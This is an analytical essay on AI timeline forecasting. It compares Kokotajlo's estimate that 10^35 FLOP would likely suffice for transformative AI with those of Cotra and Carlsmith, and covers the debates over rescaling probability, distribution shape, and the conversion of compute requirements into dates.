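Forecasts that multiply many conditions together can come out too low. Carlsmith's report estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* warns in a footnote that this structure may push estimates down, because forecasters can overlook correlations between the premises or avoid giving probabilities as extreme as they should be. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, found that his own answers multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. Listing alternatives pushes estimates up instead. Somebody who cautiously gives ten far-fetched projects a 20% chance each, and treats them as independent,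 ends up 89% sure that at least one will work.

### What other people answered

Cotra's implied answer was about 50%. Kokotajlo's 10% for long-horizon training is close to the 15% she gave her long-horizon anchor. They differ more on medium horizons, which he thought 10^35 FLOP could cover, and on the chance that AI needs as much compute as evolution or more. Their dispute is therefore narrower than the gap between 50% and 80% suggests. A good part of it is about whether training with horizons of hours or days would take more than 10^35 FLOP, and a factor of three or ten in the compute required could decide that.

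The two forecasters also combined their estimates differently. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's method as a weighted average of her anchors. Each anchor is a rival guess about the same quantity, so adding one reduces the weight on the others. Kokotajlo's designs are alternatives, so adding one can only raise the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough. For example, two estimates of 50% average to 50%, but if they are the chances of two independent projects succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Counting alternatives is right in principle because Cotra's distribution covers any method that would work, though her weights may already allow for methods that need less compute.

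Carlsmith put the probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough at 65%, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He had raised it since an earlier draft, and Kokotajlo was responding to a figure of about 55%. Carlsmith gave 35% to the narrower claim that systems trained with short horizons would be enough. The other 30 points come from the 65% of cases where those systems fall short, so he thought something else would work in about 46% of those cases.

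This suggests that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about enlarged versions of existing systems. Replacing Kokotajlo's 85% for Amp and OmegaStar with Carlsmith's 35%, and leaving all his other numbers alone, gives:

(1 − 0.65 × 0.30) × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

The match is rough because Carlsmith's 35% already reflects some doubt about horizons, so the formula counts that doubt twice. Still, the formula accounts for most of the difference between 82% and 65%. Kokotajlo said that 65% "isn't crazy" and put his own answer between 80% and 90%.

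Rohin Shah, who had challenged Neuromorph by asking why nobody had simulated a worm, was also unconvinced by the other designs, but he didn't give a probability. When Kokotajlo asked for a positive reason to think that 10^35 FLOP might not be enough, Shah pointed to the reasons in Cotra's report: people don't usually design much better things than evolution does, what evolution designed takes a lot of compute, and reproducing it with existing technology could well take more than 12 extra orders of magnitude.

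Kokotajlo thought these claims were either false or true but irrelevant, depending on what Shah meant. He had argued elsewhere that making something that does a job is much easier than copying nature's way of doing it. Shah accepted that argument but saw no conflict with his own. Shah's reasons are strongest as a claim about learning. By Cotra's estimates, a brain uses far less than 10^35 FLOP between birth and adulthood, so 10^35 FLOP is more than enough to run something as capable as a brain. It might still not be enough to train one if artificial networks learn far less efficiently than brains, or if finding a better design takes too much search. Both are possible, but that doesn't show that 50% is a better answer than 70%.

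Kokotajlo also ran a poll in the post. He had expected a cluster of answers at 10% or 20% and a larger one at 50%, and was very surprised when everybody seemed to agree with him. The poll is weak evidence. The respondents were self-selected readers of a forum where many people already expected powerful AI soon. The question came after Kokotajlo's five designs and his own answer of 90%. He also asked people to ignore disagreement from their peers, unknown problems and possible biases, which removes most of the usual reasons for giving a lower number.

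Sceptics may also have been less likely to speak up. Shah told Kokotajlo that he hadn't mentioned his doubts about the other four designs because saying he wasn't compelled by them "didn't seem like a particularly constructive comment". Other readers who found the designs unconvincing but had no specific objection may also have said nothing.

### When nobody can think of a way to fail

Kokotajlo originally put the probability at 99% because he couldn't describe any reasonably plausible way for all five projects, and others like them, to fail. The best he could do was imagine that transformative AI needs some special mental structure that only a blind search larger than Crystal Nights could find.

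Failing to think of an objection is good evidence only if a real objection would probably have come to mind. An engineer who has built twenty bridges and can't see a flaw in the next one has some reason to think it is sound. But nobody had built anything like these systems, and Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't an AI scientist and expected to be wrong in both directions. He also didn't notice his mistake about how much compute Amp's search would take until a commenter pointed it out, which shows how easy it is to miss a large problem in a short description.

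His revision is even better evidence. After some conversations, he could describe two ways that 10^35 FLOP might not be enough, and he gave one of them a 10% chance. His new 80% is better compared with the old 99% than with the old 90%, because the 90% already included an allowance for other people's views, while the 80% comes mostly from his own accounting. His own estimate of the chance of failure had therefore gone from 1% to about 20%. Even so, he said he was now more confident that he was basically right, because he had heard the opposing arguments and they didn't seem strong. That is reasonable, since an estimate that has already been tested against some criticism is less likely to change much in response to more.

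Shah objected that the difficult details appear only when people try to build the thing. This objection goes further, because no amount of conversation would answer it. He said that an armchair argument should shift his view only slightly, and that a cleverer one should shift it even less.

If a project has ten such details and researchers have an independent 90% chance of solving each, the project has only a 35% chance of working. But Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine the best version of each design, built by experts who had practised on smaller ones. With thousands of attempts, they would discover many of the details and could work around some of them. Shah's point is a strong reason to distrust 99%, but we can't use it to decide how much lower the probability should be, because it applies to nearly every ambitious technical plan, including many that eventually worked.

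In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether detailed stories distort probability estimates. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a story can't be more likely than an event it contains.

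People also underestimate the probability of causes they aren't shown. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagrams omitted several major causes, people raised the probability of "all other problems" by far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Kokotajlo's post describes at length five ways to succeed and mentions one way to fail in a single sentence, so both effects would push its readers towards a high answer.

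Kokotajlo told Carlsmith he was sad that his post had seemed to rely on a trillion being a big number, because to him it was "just a number" and didn't feel like anything. He described the designs to give it some meaning. A reader who had never considered what 10^35 FLOP could do might have started with too low a probability, and the designs would then correct a mistake. The poll can't separate that correction from the effect of vivid stories, because it had no group of readers who saw the budget without the designs.

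### Biases in the other direction

Some people told Kokotajlo that 80% or more seemed right to them too, but that they would lower it to about 50% because everything turns out to be harder than it looks. He rejected this correction because he thought the biases that lead people to underestimate the probability were probably stronger, including the wish to seem respectable, a dislike of weird conclusions, and optimism. He included optimism because he considered the early arrival of transformative AI dangerous, so it is comforting to believe that it is far away.

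These pressures are plausible, because a forecaster loses less standing by saying 50% than by saying 90% about something most experts consider strange. But they affect people differently, and on a forum where people admire bold reasoning about AI, a high number may be the respectable one. Nobody in the discussion measured either bias. Going from 80% to 50% reduces the odds from 4:1 to 1:1, which is a large correction to base on a general saying about difficulty.

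Kokotajlo gave little weight to the opinions of academic AI scientists, economists and financial markets, though they moved him slightly, and grudgingly, towards later dates. He put more trust in earlier forecasters who had expected AI to arrive when computers matched the human brain, because events so far had gone as one would expect if they were right. He also argued to Carlsmith that networks with about 10^14 to 10^16 artificial synapses would be around the size of a brain, so the period when researchers reached that range was unusually promising even without considering the scaling trends.

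This is a better defence against the charge of wishful thinking than a list of opposing biases, because it gives a reason for a particular range that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. But it constrains the size of the network much more than the compute needed to train it. Cotra's three neural network anchors all assume a model of about that size, and their medians range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

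## Spreading the probability over smaller amounts of compute

Kokotajlo's 80% applies to a budget of 10^35 FLOP, which no company will have for a long time. A forecaster needs to know how likely 10^29 or 10^31 FLOP is to be enough. His post gave no figures for those amounts, and one of its reviewers thought the five designs gave readers no help in working out how much of the 80% belongs at the low end.

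### A budget that nobody expects to have

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed the post as part of an attempt to bring something like peer review to an online AI alignment forum. All three found the designs worrying and broadly agreed that these justified moving probability from above 10^35 FLOP to below it. But they thought the post mattered only if somebody could get 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute fairly soon, and Kokotajlo hadn't defended that. After a quick look at Cotra's hardware forecasts, they concluded that most of the expected gains would have to come from technologies that did not yet work or could not yet scale. The hypothetical also multiplies bandwidth by a trillion, and bandwidth has grown much more slowly than processing speed. They wrote that some readers might even move their forecasts later if the most convincing routes to transformative AI need compute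 that nobody will have.

Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed this in the post nor believes it. He was working within Cotra's framework, where growing budgets move the world rightward along the distribution of compute requirements and better algorithms shift the whole distribution leftward. The probability by 10^35 matters because some of it may lie in the much lower range that companies will actually reach. Shimi then noticed that he had misread *by* as *at* in Kokotajlo's statement that the distribution should have the bulk of its mass *by* the 10^35 mark.

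This dealt with the hardware objection, but Shimi still had a better one. The designs need about 10^35 FLOP, so he could see why they might raise the probability assigned to amounts at or just below that, but not why they should affect anyone's view of 10^29 FLOP.

### Trillion-dollar plans and bridges

Shimi put the objection in terms of money, arguing that a plan for making a product with 10^12 dollars shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether it can be made with 10^6. If the plan would also work with 10^6 dollars, its author should have presented the cheaper version, and if it wouldn't, it is no evidence about the cheaper case.

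Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. In his example, you overhear that somebody is building a bridge near his hometown and wonder how much steel it will need. Knowing little about bridges, you consider anything from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, so you can almost rule out anything higher. Kokotajlo argued that the probability you had placed on higher amounts should spread over all the remaining amounts in proportion to the probability they already had, rather than pile up just below 450,000 tons.

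If you began by treating each factor of ten as equally likely, the chance that the bridge needs less than 10,000 tons rises from 29% to 55%. The lighter possibilities become more likely only because you have ruled out the heavier ones, and you have learned nothing about how to build a light bridge. Similarly, someone who feared that Shimi's product might be impossible at any price, and then learns that it is possible, can reasonably become more hopeful about every price.

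For AI, the rule is:

new chance that k OOMs are enough = old chance × (new chance for 12 OOMs ÷ old chance for 12 OOMs)

This applies to any k up to 12. Raising Cotra's probability for 10^35 FLOP from 50% to 80% multiplies her probability for every smaller amount by 1.6, so an amount she gave a 30% chance of being enough would now have a 48% chance.

### When rescaling gives the wrong answer

Collman objected that this rule holds only under an assumption about the evidence, and illustrated this with a game using two fair coins. A player scores 1 if coin x lands heads, 2 if x lands tails and y lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose the player sees that y is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Rescaling the remaining chances would give a 67% chance of scoring 1 and a 33% chance of scoring 2. But coin x is still fair, so the correct chances are 50%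 each.

| Coin x | Coin y | Score | Before | After seeing that y is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Tails | Tails | 3 | 25% | 0% |

Kokotajlo pointed out that this still means deleting possibilities and rescaling the rest, as long as the possibilities are the four rows of the table and not the three scores. Seeing heads on y removes the score of 3 and also half the ways of scoring 1. The question was whether something similar happens with AI.

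Collman's other example suggests that it might. Suppose a forecaster gives approach X a 20% chance of working, and thinks it would need at most five extra orders of magnitude of compute if it did. Without X, five would almost certainly be too few. The forecaster also sees a 30% chance of needing 13 or more extra orders of magnitude. Then evidence arrives that a different approach, Y, is 95% likely to work with 12 or fewer. This evidence doesn't affect X's chances, so the 20% should stay the same. The table assumes that the two approaches are independent and that nothing else works with 12 or fewer if both fail.

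| Compute needed | Before | Correct answer | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to +5 OOMs | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| +6 to +12 OOMs | 50% | 76% | 69% |
| +13 OOMs or more | 30% | 4% | 4% |

Bayes' theorem shows exactly when the rule works. Write T_k for the hypothesis that transformative AI needs k extra orders of magnitude, and E for the evidence. Then:

P(T_k given E) is proportional to P(T_k) × P(E given T_k)

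Rescaling is correct if E is equally likely under every surviving hypothesis. If E is only the fact that 12 orders of magnitude are enough, this condition holds, because E is certain whenever the real requirement is 12 or less. But a reader of Kokotajlo's post learns more specifically that certain designs look as though they would work. That evidence could be less likely if AI needs only three extra orders of magnitude because of some trick unrelated to those designs.

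Collman attributed perhaps 80% of his probability for fewer than four orders of magnitude to surprising effects, such as several improvements that strengthen one another, and 20% to enlarging existing methods. Kokotajlo's designs concern enlarging existing methods, so they should affect only the 20%. If the total started at 10% and that part grew by a factor of 1.6, the total would rise to 11.2%, compared with 16% if all of it were rescaled. Collman stressed that his numbers were off the top of his head, but he was confident that the right answer lay between full rescaling and no change.

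Kokotajlo conceded that readers know something about how the evidence bears on low budgets. He still thought rescaling was roughly right for most readers, because his post didn't discuss fewer than seven orders of magnitude and so gave no obvious reason to lower the probability of that range. He also gave an argument for going further than rescaling. If the designs would probably work with 12 orders of magnitude, they would work almost as well with 11, and nearly as well with 10. The evidence that rules out needing 13 therefore also makes it less likely that AI needs 11 or 12, which shifts still more probability towards the smaller amounts. Collman agreed for readers who think the designs would work with much less than their full budget. He expected some of those readers to add more to the range from five to eight than to the range from one to four.

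### The designs with a millionth of the compute

Much of this depends on how well the designs would work with less compute. Kokotajlo later said he wished people would debate, among other things, whether a six-OOM OmegaStar was much less likely to work than the original, or whether the reasons for and against were basically the same. It is easy to redo the arithmetic for that version with 10^29 FLOP.

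| Design | With 10^35 FLOP | With 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 10^15 parameters, 30,000 games | 10^11 parameters, 1,000 games |
| Amp | 2 × 10^14 parameters; 50,000 programs for 50,000 generations | 2 × 10^13 parameters; 1,000 programs for 1,000 generations |
| Crystal Nights | 3 million times cheaper than evolution | 3 trillion times cheaper than evolution |
| Neuromorph | 30 billion simulated brain-years | 30,000 simulated brain-years |
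| Skunkworks | A million times more compute per simulation, a million designs | A thousand times more compute per simulation, a thousand designs |

Crystal Nights has no realistic chance at this level, since nobody has proposed shortcuts that would cut its compute by a factor of three trillion. Kokotajlo said his calculations for it probably counted as evidence against a six-OOM version. Neuromorph would have to find a working brain in 30,000 tries instead of 30 billion. OmegaStar would be smaller than GPT-3, which removes most of the reason to expect it to be clever.

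Amp does much better. Training a model of 2 × 10^13 parameters on 4 × 10^14 tokens would use about half the budget and roughly all the good public text that researchers think exists. The remaining 5 × 10^28 FLOP would be enough for a search in which each program makes about 1.3 million calls of 1,000 tokens. The model is a tenth the size of the one in the 10^35 FLOP version of Amp, and each program still does a lot of work before somebody scores it. Since the larger budget mostly adds more search, a reader who expects Amp to work because of its language model has little reason to think it needs all 12 orders of magnitude.

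Shimi's objection therefore applies to only some of the designs. Someone who reached 80% mainly through Crystal Nights has learned almost nothing about whether 10^29 FLOP would be enough, while someone who reached it through Amp should keep much of that confidence at the lower amount. Carlsmith told Kokotajlo that much of his probability for early AI came from scaled-up short-horizon systems, and he put the chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough, by any method, at 25%.

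### Sixty points in six steps

Kokotajlo also had an argument that doesn't depend on how anyone updates. Someone who is 80% sure that 12 orders of magnitude are enough but only 20% sure that six are enough must put 60% probability on the requirement falling between +7 and +12. Kokotajlo considered this overconfident because nobody in 2021 understood AI well enough to be 60% sure that the requirement fell in such a narrow band.

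He drew the distribution on a grid, with 1% on needing one extra order of magnitude of compute, 2% on needing two, 3% on needing three, and only 2% on even repeating evolution failing. He thought the result looked silly because it had to climb steeply towards +12 and then fall, and he asked why anyone should be so much more confident in +11 than in +13.

The "rising" column below continues his opening figures in that way. The "rounded" column meets the same conditions with a gentler shape, and the last column has the kind of sudden drop Shimi defended.

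| Compute needed | Rising to +12 | Rounded | Cliff after +12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to +3 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| +4 to +6 | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| +7 | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| +8 | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| +9 | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| +10 | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| +11 | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| +12 | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| +13 | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| +14 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| +15 to +18 | 8% | 8% | 3% |
| More than +18, or never | 2% | 2% | 15% |

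The rounded version resembles a bell curve centred on +9 with a standard deviation of about 3.6 orders of magnitude, which doesn't look silly. About 95% of such a curve lies between +2 and +16, a factor of 10^14, so a person can hold this view without claiming to know much about AI. Kokotajlo's picture looked worse because it kept rising until +12, which the 80% and 20% figures don't require.

The argument has more force against narrower views. A bell curve with 80% by +12 and only 5% by +6 has a standard deviation of about 2.4, and puts the chance of needing three orders of magnitude or fewer at roughly 1 in 500. Cotra's own inputs make such confidence hard to defend. For a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, she thought the number of parameters could be anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17, depending on how often the model uses each one. Under her scaling law, that range alone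 changes the training compute by a factor of more than 1,000, before accounting for uncertainty about the horizon length or how much computing a brain does.

Carlsmith resisted a stronger version of Kokotajlo's claim, that 80% by +12 implies at least 40% by +6. He said this seemed to require spreading the probability evenly over all 12 steps, which is a much bigger commitment than avoiding a spike. After seeing Kokotajlo's graphs, he accepted "something in the vicinity" if the total really was 80%. His own total was lower, which made it easier to have a flat distribution with more than half of it above +6. Kokotajlo agreed that someone with only 55% by +12 could put relatively little by +6.

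Shimi defended the cliff. He reasoned that if researchers still couldn't build transformative AI with a trillion times more compute, doing it with current methods must be fundamentally difficult, and another tenfold increase would hardly help. He thought nearly all the remaining probability should then go to needing vastly more compute or new ideas. He admitted that it felt odd to reason about +13 from an imagined failure at +12, and that the argument might be completely wrong.

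Shimi has a point about +13, but the same reasoning applies to smaller increases in compute. In the cliff column, if 11 orders of magnitude have failed, the twelfth has a 38% chance of working, and if that fails too, the thirteenth has a 5% chance. Yet failure with 10^34 FLOP would be nearly as discouraging as failure with 10^35, and the twelfth step is special only because it reaches Cotra's median. Someone who takes Shimi's argument seriously should expect each late step to add little, and can then reach 80% by +12 only by putting more probability on the early ones, so the argument for a cliff supports Kokotajlo.

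### How much lies below each anchor

Kokotajlo thought people who share his 80% should assign at least 50% by +9 orders of magnitude and "at least, idk, 25%" by +6. He thought anyone whose probability fell faster than that was too sure of their ability to extrapolate from existing data. He himself thought the first six orders of magnitude deserved about as much probability as the next six, or about 40% each.

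His minimum schedule puts 55 percentage points of probability between +7 and +12, just under the 60 he had called overconfident. It also gives more probability to the steps from +10 to +12 than to the three steps before them, although he had argued that the distribution should start falling several orders of magnitude before +12.

| Forecaster | By +6 (10^29) | By +9 (10^32) | By +12 (10^35) | Part of the +12 total that lies by +6 |
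|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, minimum for others | 25% | 50% | 80% | 31% |
| Kokotajlo, own view | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Carlsmith | 25% | 45% | 65% | 38% |
| Cotra | 10% | 27% | 50% | 20% |

The +9 figures for Carlsmith and for Kokotajlo's own view are linear interpolations between the other two figures for each. Also, Carlsmith's numbers are for APS systems, which differ slightly from transformative AI.

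Cotra's figures for +6 and +9 are rough estimates, since she published her combined distribution as a chart. They come from treating each of her anchors as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on its median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. With her weights applied, the curves put 50% of the probability below 10^35 FLOP, which agrees with Kokotajlo's ruler. But the ruler can't show how wide the curves should be. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the probability by +6 would be 7%, and with four it would be 13%.

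The same estimates can be used to compare the forecasters at each anchor's median. The "rescaled" column is Cotra's distribution with its total probability at 10^35 FLOP raised to 80% by Kokotajlo's rule.

| Anchor | Median, FLOP | Cotra | Cotra, rescaled | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo, minimum | Kokotajlo, own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 6% | 10% | 21% | 21% | 33% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 32% | 38% | 42% | 53% |
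| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 38% | 61% | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 46% | 73% | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 70% | 88% | at least 65% | at least 80% | at least 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 82% | 93% | at least 65% | at least 80% | at least 80% |

Near the top of the range, the probabilities depend mostly on Kokotajlo's 80%. All three columns that start from it put 73% to 77% below the medium-horizon median, whether the lower steps follow the shape of Cotra's distribution or Kokotajlo's. The columns differ more at lower amounts of compute, where Cotra's rescaled distribution puts 10% below the lifetime median and Kokotajlo's own view puts 33%.

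Kokotajlo puts about four times as much probability as Cotra on the lower six orders of magnitude, up to +6. His higher total, 80% rather than 50%, accounts for a factor of 1.6. The other factor of 2.5 arises because he puts half of his total in that range, while Cotra puts about a fifth of hers there. He wrote his post to draw attention to the disagreement over the total, but the disagreement over how to spread it matters more for the amounts of compute that companies might reach soon.

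Rescaling Cotra's distribution gives 16% by +6, well under the 25% that Kokotajlo considered the minimum. If Collman is right that most of the low-end probability shouldn't grow, the figure is 11%. In a footnote to the post, Kokotajlo called the result of pure rescaling obviously silly because it leaves a sharp drop at 10^35, and said that a sensible distribution should already be tapering off by then.

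Another way to put 80% of the probability below 10^35 FLOP is to shift Cotra's whole curve left by a little over five orders of magnitude. Part of the curve then lies below 10^23 FLOP, which Cotra had ruled out, and removing that part leaves about 40% by +6, the same as Kokotajlo's own figure. But shifting the curve means believing that every anchor overstates the requirement by a factor of about 200,000. Somebody could conclude from the five designs that needing more than 10^35 FLOP is unlikely without believing anything like that about the anchors.

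In a reply to Kokotajlo about a draft of the report, Cotra explained that people who doubt the high requirements should give less weight to the anchors that predict them. Removing the long-horizon and evolution anchors, along with the 10% for "none of these", raises the probability at 10^35 FLOP to only 72%, because a large part of the medium-horizon curve still lies above that mark. The probability at 10^29 FLOP becomes 15%, close to what rescaling gives.

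Getting 40% by +6 and 80% by +12 from the same six curves requires a much more drastic change, with roughly half the weight on the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave 5%, and another third on the short-horizon anchor. Someone with those weights thinks it quite likely that an artificial network can learn about as efficiently as a child. Kokotajlo had asked about something similar, a network with 10^15 parameters that trains for 30 subjective years, and Cotra called its success "pretty unlikely, but not crazy".

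Cotra was more favourable to short horizons. She thought that models with quick feedback, using techniques much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of people's economically valuable work, including customer service calls and much routine programming. This is a reason to take 10^31 FLOP seriously, though changing 5% of the work would fall far short of an industrial revolution.

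The choice of anchors also affects the low end more than the median. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast that kept only the medium-horizon anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change. This is true only near the middle of the distribution. With the bell curves used here, that anchor alone gives 57% at 10^35 FLOP, close to the original 50%, but only about 3% at 10^29, a third of the original figure.

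The designs therefore justify a modest increase at +6, from about 10% to between 11% and 16%. A forecaster could reasonably reach 25% if they also believe that Amp, or an enlarged language model without the elaborate search, would work with far less than its full compute budget. Carlsmith reached 25% on those grounds with a total of only 65%. For 40%, a forecaster needs positive reasons to expect success within six orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo told Shimi that he had such reasons but that they weren't the focus of the post.

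### Why he asked about 10^35

The starting point for counting orders of magnitude varies slightly. Kokotajlo's 10^35 is 12 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, but GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23, and 12 orders of magnitude above that is 3 × 10^35. When he later placed the middle of Carlsmith's distribution at about +10, he counted from GPT-3 and used 3 × 10^33. This difference of half an order of magnitude shifts the probability by three or four percentage points near the middle of Cotra's distribution and by about two points around +6, so it doesn't change any of these comparisons much.

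The choice of +12 orders of magnitude over +6 matters far more. Shimi said that readers would naturally infer that Kokotajlo couldn't make a case for +6, and Kokotajlo accepted that the choice looked suspicious. He explained that he was uneasy about sketching powerful AI in public, and he told nostalgebraist that he could have made much the same point with +6, though not with +3. He also thought he could have written a version for +9, and that each lower version would have been only slightly less plausible than the one above it.

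This explanation removes some of the suspicion, since someone who had a good six-OOM design and worried about publishing it would behave exactly as he did. But it can't replace the missing argument. Readers could examine OmegaStar and Crystal Nights, and their objections led him to lower his estimate at 10^35, but they had no comparable chance to test his 40% at 10^29.

Kokotajlo chose 10^41 FLOP as an alternative threshold for sceptics because it would be enough to repeat evolution without any shortcuts. He chose 10^29 for enthusiasts because he thought a language model trained with that much compute would outperform people at predicting text and at the other tests researchers had tried. He was wrong about text prediction, but Finnveden's projections for the other tests still make 10^29 a sensible threshold.

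Asking about 10^29 FLOP may also have been better for everyone. At 10^35 FLOP, Kokotajlo's odds of success are 4 to 1 and Cotra's are even, a fourfold difference. At 10^29 FLOP, his odds are 2 to 3 and hers are about 1 to 9, a sixfold difference, and the answer directly affects forecasts for the next decade. A poll at 10^29 would also have shown whether the readers who agreed with him about a trillionfold increase in compute agreed about a millionfold one.

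## Turning the probabilities into dates

A requirements distribution doesn't include dates, so to get from "a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough" to "a 50% chance by 2050", a forecaster has to estimate when somebody will be able to afford a training run equivalent to 10^35 FLOP in 2020 units. Cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms bring that date closer.

### Three ways to gain twelve orders of magnitude

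The three inputs multiply:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020

Their orders of magnitude therefore add. In 2020 Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. Thirty years of that is 12 halvings, a factor of about 4,000, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. She expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed at about the same pace, which adds another 3.6. The rest comes from spending. In a reply under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo recalled that she allowed up to five orders of magnitude for it. Starting from the million dollars or so that AlphaStar cost, that means a training run of $100 billion. The total by 2050 is:

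3.6 + 3.6 + 5 = 12.2

So the world reaches the equivalent of +12 OOMs around 2050. Since +12 is the median of Cotra's requirements distribution, 2050 is roughly her median date for transformative AI.

Spending differs from the other two inputs because its growth soon hits a limit. A company can quickly raise its budget from a million dollars to a billion, but nobody can keep multiplying a budget by ten once it is a noticeable share of the world economy.

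*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra put most of her effort into the requirements distribution and relatively little into these three inputs. For hardware, Kokotajlo gave the historical average as a halving every 1.5 years. Cotra chose a slower pace because Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, seemed to be faltering.

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 researchers could match a 2012 image classifier with 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, and such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes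 her saying that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the forecast, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the 16-month figure the other way.

### From 2050 to 2040

In a footnote, Kokotajlo worked out how much an answer of 80% at 10^35 FLOP would change Cotra's median date if her three inputs stayed the same.

1. Cotra has 50% of her probability below 10^35 FLOP. Raising this to 80% moves 30 percentage points from above the mark to below it.
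2. He spread those 30 points in proportion to the probability already there, the rule that Collman disputed.
3. Cotra's forecast reaches 30% a little after 2040. The amounts of compute that are affordable by then hold 30 of the 50 points below the mark, or 60% of them.
4. They therefore receive 60% of the 30 extra points, which is 18.
5. Adding 18 to 30 gives 48%, so the new median comes just after the old 30% mark.

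The median moves from a little after 2050 to a little after 2040, even with no increase in the expected rate of technological improvement.

Kokotajlo read the 2040 figure off Cotra's spreadsheet by eye, but it seems about right. Treating her anchors as bell curves puts her 30% mark near +9.5 orders of magnitude. At her rates for hardware and algorithms, the world reaches that level in 2043 if spending grows evenly until 2050, or in 2039 if all five orders of magnitude of spending growth happen by 2030.

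He thought ten years understated the shift, partly because his own answer was then 90%, and partly because smoothing out the sharp drop at 10^35 FLOP would move probability toward lower amounts of compute. The minimum he suggested for people who share his 80% reaches 50% at +9 OOMs, which gives a median date between 2037 and 2042, depending on how soon the spending comes. His own view reaches 50% at about +7.5 OOMs, which gives a median date between 2030 and 2038.

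He also checked how much hardware prices mattered. He thought Cotra should have allowed about a 50% chance that Moore's Law would continue at its older pace. But when he made this certain in her spreadsheet, the median moved only five years, to about 2045, which was half the shift he got from changing the answer at 10^35 FLOP. The simple sum gives the same date. With prices halving every 1.5 years, hardware contributes six orders of magnitude by 2050 instead of 3.6, and the total reaches +12 in 2045 if spending grows evenly.

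### Seventy-five years or ten

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, questioned how anyone could get from +12 OOMs to worries about 2030. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year, a trend known as "AI and Compute", but that growth had recently stalled. Demski reasoned that if the fast growth was temporary, compute should return to its older trend of about eight orders of magnitude in five decades, and gaining 12 would take 75 years. If the fast trend continued, it would take only 12 years, and danger by 2030 would make sense. He didn't see how Kokotajlo's conclusion could not depend on which trend was right.

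Kokotajlo replied that neither he nor Cotra had extended the fast trend, which had always been too steep to last. They assumed roughly the historical rate of two orders of magnitude per decade, plus extra spending as transformative AI came closer.

This is a good answer to the 75-year estimate, which leaves out most of what Cotra counts. Increased spending provides five of the 12 orders of magnitude, leaving seven. Demski's older trend provides 1.6 per decade and Cotra's algorithmic progress another 1.2, so the remaining seven take 25 years. That still puts the date well after 2030, and Kokotajlo's case for 2030 depends on needing much less than +12.

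He was "quite confident" that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six extra orders of magnitude of compute were enough to build it with 2020's ideas. If eight were enough, he thought it would probably still arrive by then.

The two claims require very different budgets. Ten years at Cotra's rates make compute 16 times cheaper and algorithms 16 times more efficient, a combined factor of 256. At AlphaStar's price, +6 OOMs would have cost a trillion dollars in 2020, so by 2030 it would cost about $4 billion. A large technology company could pay that, but +8 would cost about $390 billion. Cotra thought it would take decades for anyone to spend a trillion dollars on training, while Kokotajlo thought it might happen by 2030. He also expected somewhat faster progress in hardware and algorithms than she did, which would lower the cost.

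Training runs this large also face obstacles other than money. Carlsmith gave a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough, then subtracted five percentage points for the engineering, data collection, recruitment and accumulated experience that such a project would need. That left him at about 20% by 2030, before allowing for new techniques. He wasn't certain that anyone would spend even $50 billion on a single training run by then. Kokotajlo accepted that the world might lack the factories or electricity for +8, but he treated such problems as delays of a couple of years.

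Kokotajlo's own figure for 2030 was 50%. His distribution has a little over half its probability at or below +8, so the figure fits only if +8 is affordable by 2030. He told Carlsmith that 20% and 50% were not very different for making decisions. Carlsmith thought the difference could well matter.

### When AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how useful AI becomes. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a more detailed model for Open Philanthropy in which progress depends on how much work goes into research. Companies invest more as AI becomes more valuable, and AI gradually takes over some of the research itself.

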